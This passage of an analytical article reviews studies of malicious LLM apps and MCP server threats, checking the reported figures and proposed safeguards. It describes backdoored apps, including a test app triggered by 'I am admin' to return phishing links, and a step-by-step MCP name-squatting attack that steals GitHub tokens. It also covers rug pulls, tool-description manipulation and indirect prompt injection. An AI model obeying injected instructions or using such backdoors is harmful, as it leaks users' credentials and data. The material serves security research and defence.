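Neither percentage is a good estimate for LLM apps in general. The 2% figure counts every unexamined app as harmless. The 28% figure gives too much weight to FlowGPT, which had 4% of the apps but 44% of the available instructions. FlowGPT accounted for 13,562 of the flagged apps, or about 85%. In the other stores combined, about 7.5% of the apps with available instructions were flagged.

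GPT Store made up 84% of the collection, so its 3.19% affects the overall result most. But the researchers got those instructions by prompting the apps to reveal them, and apps whose instructions could be extracted this way may differ from the rest. The published paper still gives two totals for GPT Store, 663,119 apps in its table and 730,420 in its description of the source dataset. Only the smaller number fits the overall total of 786,036. The researchers removed incomplete and duplicate entries, which may explain the difference.

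Character.AI doesn't display all its apps, so the researchers searched it with 232 keywords drawn from ToxicDict's categories. They acknowledge that this partly explains Character.AI's high share.

The detectors mostly found sexual content, violence and profanity, so "malicious intent" is also a strong name for the category. ToxicDict's most common matches include "love", "fight" and "power". FlowGPT allows adult content if the developer labels it, and 11,462 of the labelled apps had public instructions. The detectors flagged 77.86% of these, or about 8,900 apps. More than half of all the apps with "malicious intent" therefore seem to have been labelled adult apps. Some may still harm users, but the total does not measure how many apps developers designed to do harm.

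Hou and colleagues checked 374 results by hand and found 92.51% of them correct. At that rate, about 1,200 of the 15,996 would be false alarms. The check measures how well the detectors applied the study's definition of harmful content, but it can't establish what a developer intended.

The misleading descriptions are similarly mixed. One app was described as "the most secure AI source", but its instructions contained code for spreading viruses. Another, "Book Summary", had only the word "hello" as its instructions, which looks more like an unfinished experiment than a deception. The total for this layer also seems slightly out of date. Between the preprint and the published version, the researchers added Character.AI to the check and found 268 more misleading descriptions, but left the total at 16,376. It should probably be 16,644, which is still 2.1%.

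To measure excessive data collection, the researchers compared the data types listed in each outside service's technical description with those in its privacy policy. They concluded that 1,366 apps collected sensitive data in violation of their policies. One of the services with the most undeclared data types belonged to the US National Park Service. Its undeclared types included photos, longitude and "passport". A parks database is more likely to supply photos and coordinates of parks than to collect them from users, so some of these cases may be false alarms.

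The evidence that the reputation of a developer's web address is a poor guide to an app's safety is weaker than it appears. VirusTotal flagged 677 developers' web addresses, which belonged to the makers of 4,264 apps, and the researchers found malicious intent in only 106 of those apps (2.49%). But nearly all these addresses came from GPT Store, where the researchers had instructions for about 3% of apps. If that share holds here, they could have examined only about 150 of the 4,264 apps, and would have found malicious intent in most of those.

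The backdoor tests are better evidence, because the researchers observed what the apps produced. However, they don't report giving the same prompts to the underlying models or to ordinary apps, so it is unclear how much of the risk came from the apps rather than the underlying models. The breakdown by type of attack is also misleading. It lists only 28 apps under phishing, yet all ten apps in a random sample produced phishing material at least some of the time. The five categories add up to 616, so each app seems to be counted under only one.

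The paper's clearest example of a backdoor in the usual sense, a hidden way in, is an app the researchers built themselves. They published TaskMaster, an apparently ordinary task manager, on GPT Store. When a user typed "I am admin", it returned an address from a hidden list of phishing sites. They deleted the app after the test. The test showed that such an app could get into the store, but did not measure how many others had.

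The researchers reported 2,587 apps to GPT Store, and 1,643 of them (64%) were gone by the time they submitted the paper. By comparison, 5,462 apps, less than 1% of the whole collection, disappeared during the five months of data collection. The reports probably caused most of the removals, although some developers may have withdrawn their own apps.

### Copycat assistants

In *LLM App Squatting and Cloning* (2025), Xie, Hou and colleagues applied the group's earlier work on phone apps to LLM app stores. For the 2020 study of mobile app squatting, the researchers had altered the names of 500 popular apps in 11 ways to generate likely imitations, then searched app markets for them. For the new study, they started from 1,000 popular LLM apps and built a tool, LLMappCrazy, that uses 14 such methods.

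The team found 3,509 squatting apps and 9,575 cases of cloning across six stores. In samples, 18.7% of the squatting apps and 4.9% of the clones behaved maliciously. The 2020 study classed more than half of its squatting apps as malicious. However, the group's phone studies relied heavily on antivirus engines, which can't judge an assistant that consists of written instructions, so the lower rate doesn't show that LLM squatting is safer.

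Cloning is also harder to establish for LLM apps than for mobile apps. WuKong compared program code after removing shared libraries, while LLMappCrazy compares text by characters and by meaning. Two developers who each write a simple translation assistant may produce nearly the same text without copying, and that text has no shared libraries to remove before the comparison.

### Threats to MCP servers

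A person usually chooses the app in an LLM store, whereas with MCP an AI application can choose a tool itself by reading the names and descriptions that the connected servers provide. The first version of the group's MCP paper divided a server's life cycle into creation, operation and update. In the October 2025 version, Hou and colleagues describe four phases with 16 activities and list 16 threats.

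| Phase | Threats that begin there | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | 7 | Verified publishers; scans of tool descriptions |
| Deployment | 1 | Installers that check signatures and show where the software came from |
| Operation | 5 | Limits on access; treating data from tools as untrusted |
| Maintenance | 3 | Version records; reviews of permissions and logs |

The paper also groups the threats by attacker: malicious developers, external attackers and malicious users. A fourth group, "security flaws", covers problems such as outdated versions, which can arise without an attacker.

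Seven of the 16 threats begin at creation. The taxonomy classifies risks without measuring how often they occur, so it doesn't show what share of attacks begin at that stage. The researchers built a demonstration server for each type of risk and ran it in an isolated environment to show that the attacks were feasible. They left success rates and differences between models to later work.

In September 2025 they counted 26 directories where people find MCP servers, the largest of which listed 26,404 servers. In a random sample of 300 entries from another large directory, MCP.so, 30 had "MCP" in their names but were unrelated to the protocol, and 18 were unfinished or unavailable. About one entry in six was not a usable MCP server, so the directories' totals are a poor measure of the protocol's use.

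### From a misleading name to a safeguard

One of the threats is a close relative of app squatting. The researchers demonstrated it with two servers called "github-mcp" and "mcp-github", both of which appeared to connect an AI application to the code-hosting site GitHub. The second was malicious. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker publishes a server with a plausible name and description.
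2. A user asks the AI application to save some code changes to GitHub.
3. The application compares the available servers by name and description, and picks the malicious one.
4. That server saves the changes as requested, but also sends the user's access token and code to the attacker.
5. The application reports success, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

Neither name proves who published the server, so Hou and colleagues propose signed manifests, files that cryptographically tie a server's name to a verified publisher. They also want a central or shared authority to keep names unique, and applications to prioritize verified servers and show users who published each server. In the example, the application could then detect, before handing over the token, that "mcp-github" didn't come from GitHub.

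A signature shows who published a server, but not that the server is safe. The paper also describes "rug pulls", in which a developer offers a useful server, waits until people trust it and then adds malicious code. The same verified publisher could sign both versions. The researchers suggest version pinning, which keeps an application on a version that someone has already checked, and clear notice of updates to counter this threat.

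Preference manipulation doesn't require a false name. The researchers offered an AI application three tools that could all add two numbers, and it chose the one described as the best and most reliable. Checking the publisher would not remove this bias, so they suggest auditing descriptions for manipulative wording and presenting tools in random order.

### Where the defences belong

A list of safeguards is only useful if it is clear who should apply each one. The phase in which a threat begins doesn't determine who that should be. When a malicious developer hides instructions in a tool's description during the creation phase, for example, someone else has to scan the description for them.

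The paper handles this case well. In its proposal, the platform that publishes the tool runs the scan, and the host (the AI application that uses the tool) removes commands from descriptions before the model reads them. The host can also watch for odd behaviour, such as a calculator trying to open a network connection.

Its advice on indirect prompt injection is much less specific than its plan for checking tool descriptions. In the researchers' example, an attacker posts a message on a public GitHub page, and an AI application that reads it then opens the user's private files. They say defences must treat data from tools as potentially hostile and neutralise harmful instructions in it. They don't say whether the server, the host or the model should do this, or how it could reliably tell an instruction from ordinary text.

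The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, has since published more detailed guidance that divides MCP risks into twelve categories and almost forty threats. It separates older security problems that AI and MCP make worse from new kinds of attack. The number of threats depends on how finely each list divides the risks, so the longer list doesn't show that MCP became more dangerous after the Wuhan paper.

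### Other studies of LLM software

The group has also examined the software built around models. TaintP2X, a tool from a paper for the 2026 software engineering conference ICSE, traces text from a model through an application to find where it could trigger a dangerous operation, such as a system command. The 2025 study of AI coding editors found that instructions hidden in outside material could make an editor run commands its user never asked for.

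Another 2025 study, led by Hou, measured LLM services that people run on their own machines. The researchers found about 320,000 services reachable from the public internet, some of which answered requests without a password.

### Recommendations to stores, developers and regulators

Wang's published positions on LLM products appear in these joint papers. In the app store study, for which he is the corresponding author, Hou and colleagues call for laws on privacy, security and accountability. They want regulators to require regular audits of LLM apps and penalize companies that don't comply. They ask store operators to monitor apps in real time and share information about threats with one another. They also want developers to explain how their own apps handle data instead of relying on another company's privacy policy, and users to choose trusted developers and report harmful apps.

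The evidence supports better enforcement more strongly than new laws. GPT Store already had detailed rules, yet many of the apps the researchers reported had stayed up until then. Coze and Cici had no usage guidelines for developers, but their owner could add them without legislation. The paper cites the 616 apps with backdoors as a reason for regulation, but it doesn't examine existing laws or compare stores under different laws.

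For MCP, Hou and colleagues advise developers to use fixed versions of outside code and to build servers so that others can confirm that the program matches its source code. They want installers to show users where a server came from and ask for confirmation before running it. They also warn about setup instructions that have users store access keys as plain text in a predictable place, where an attacker who gets into the computer can easily find them.
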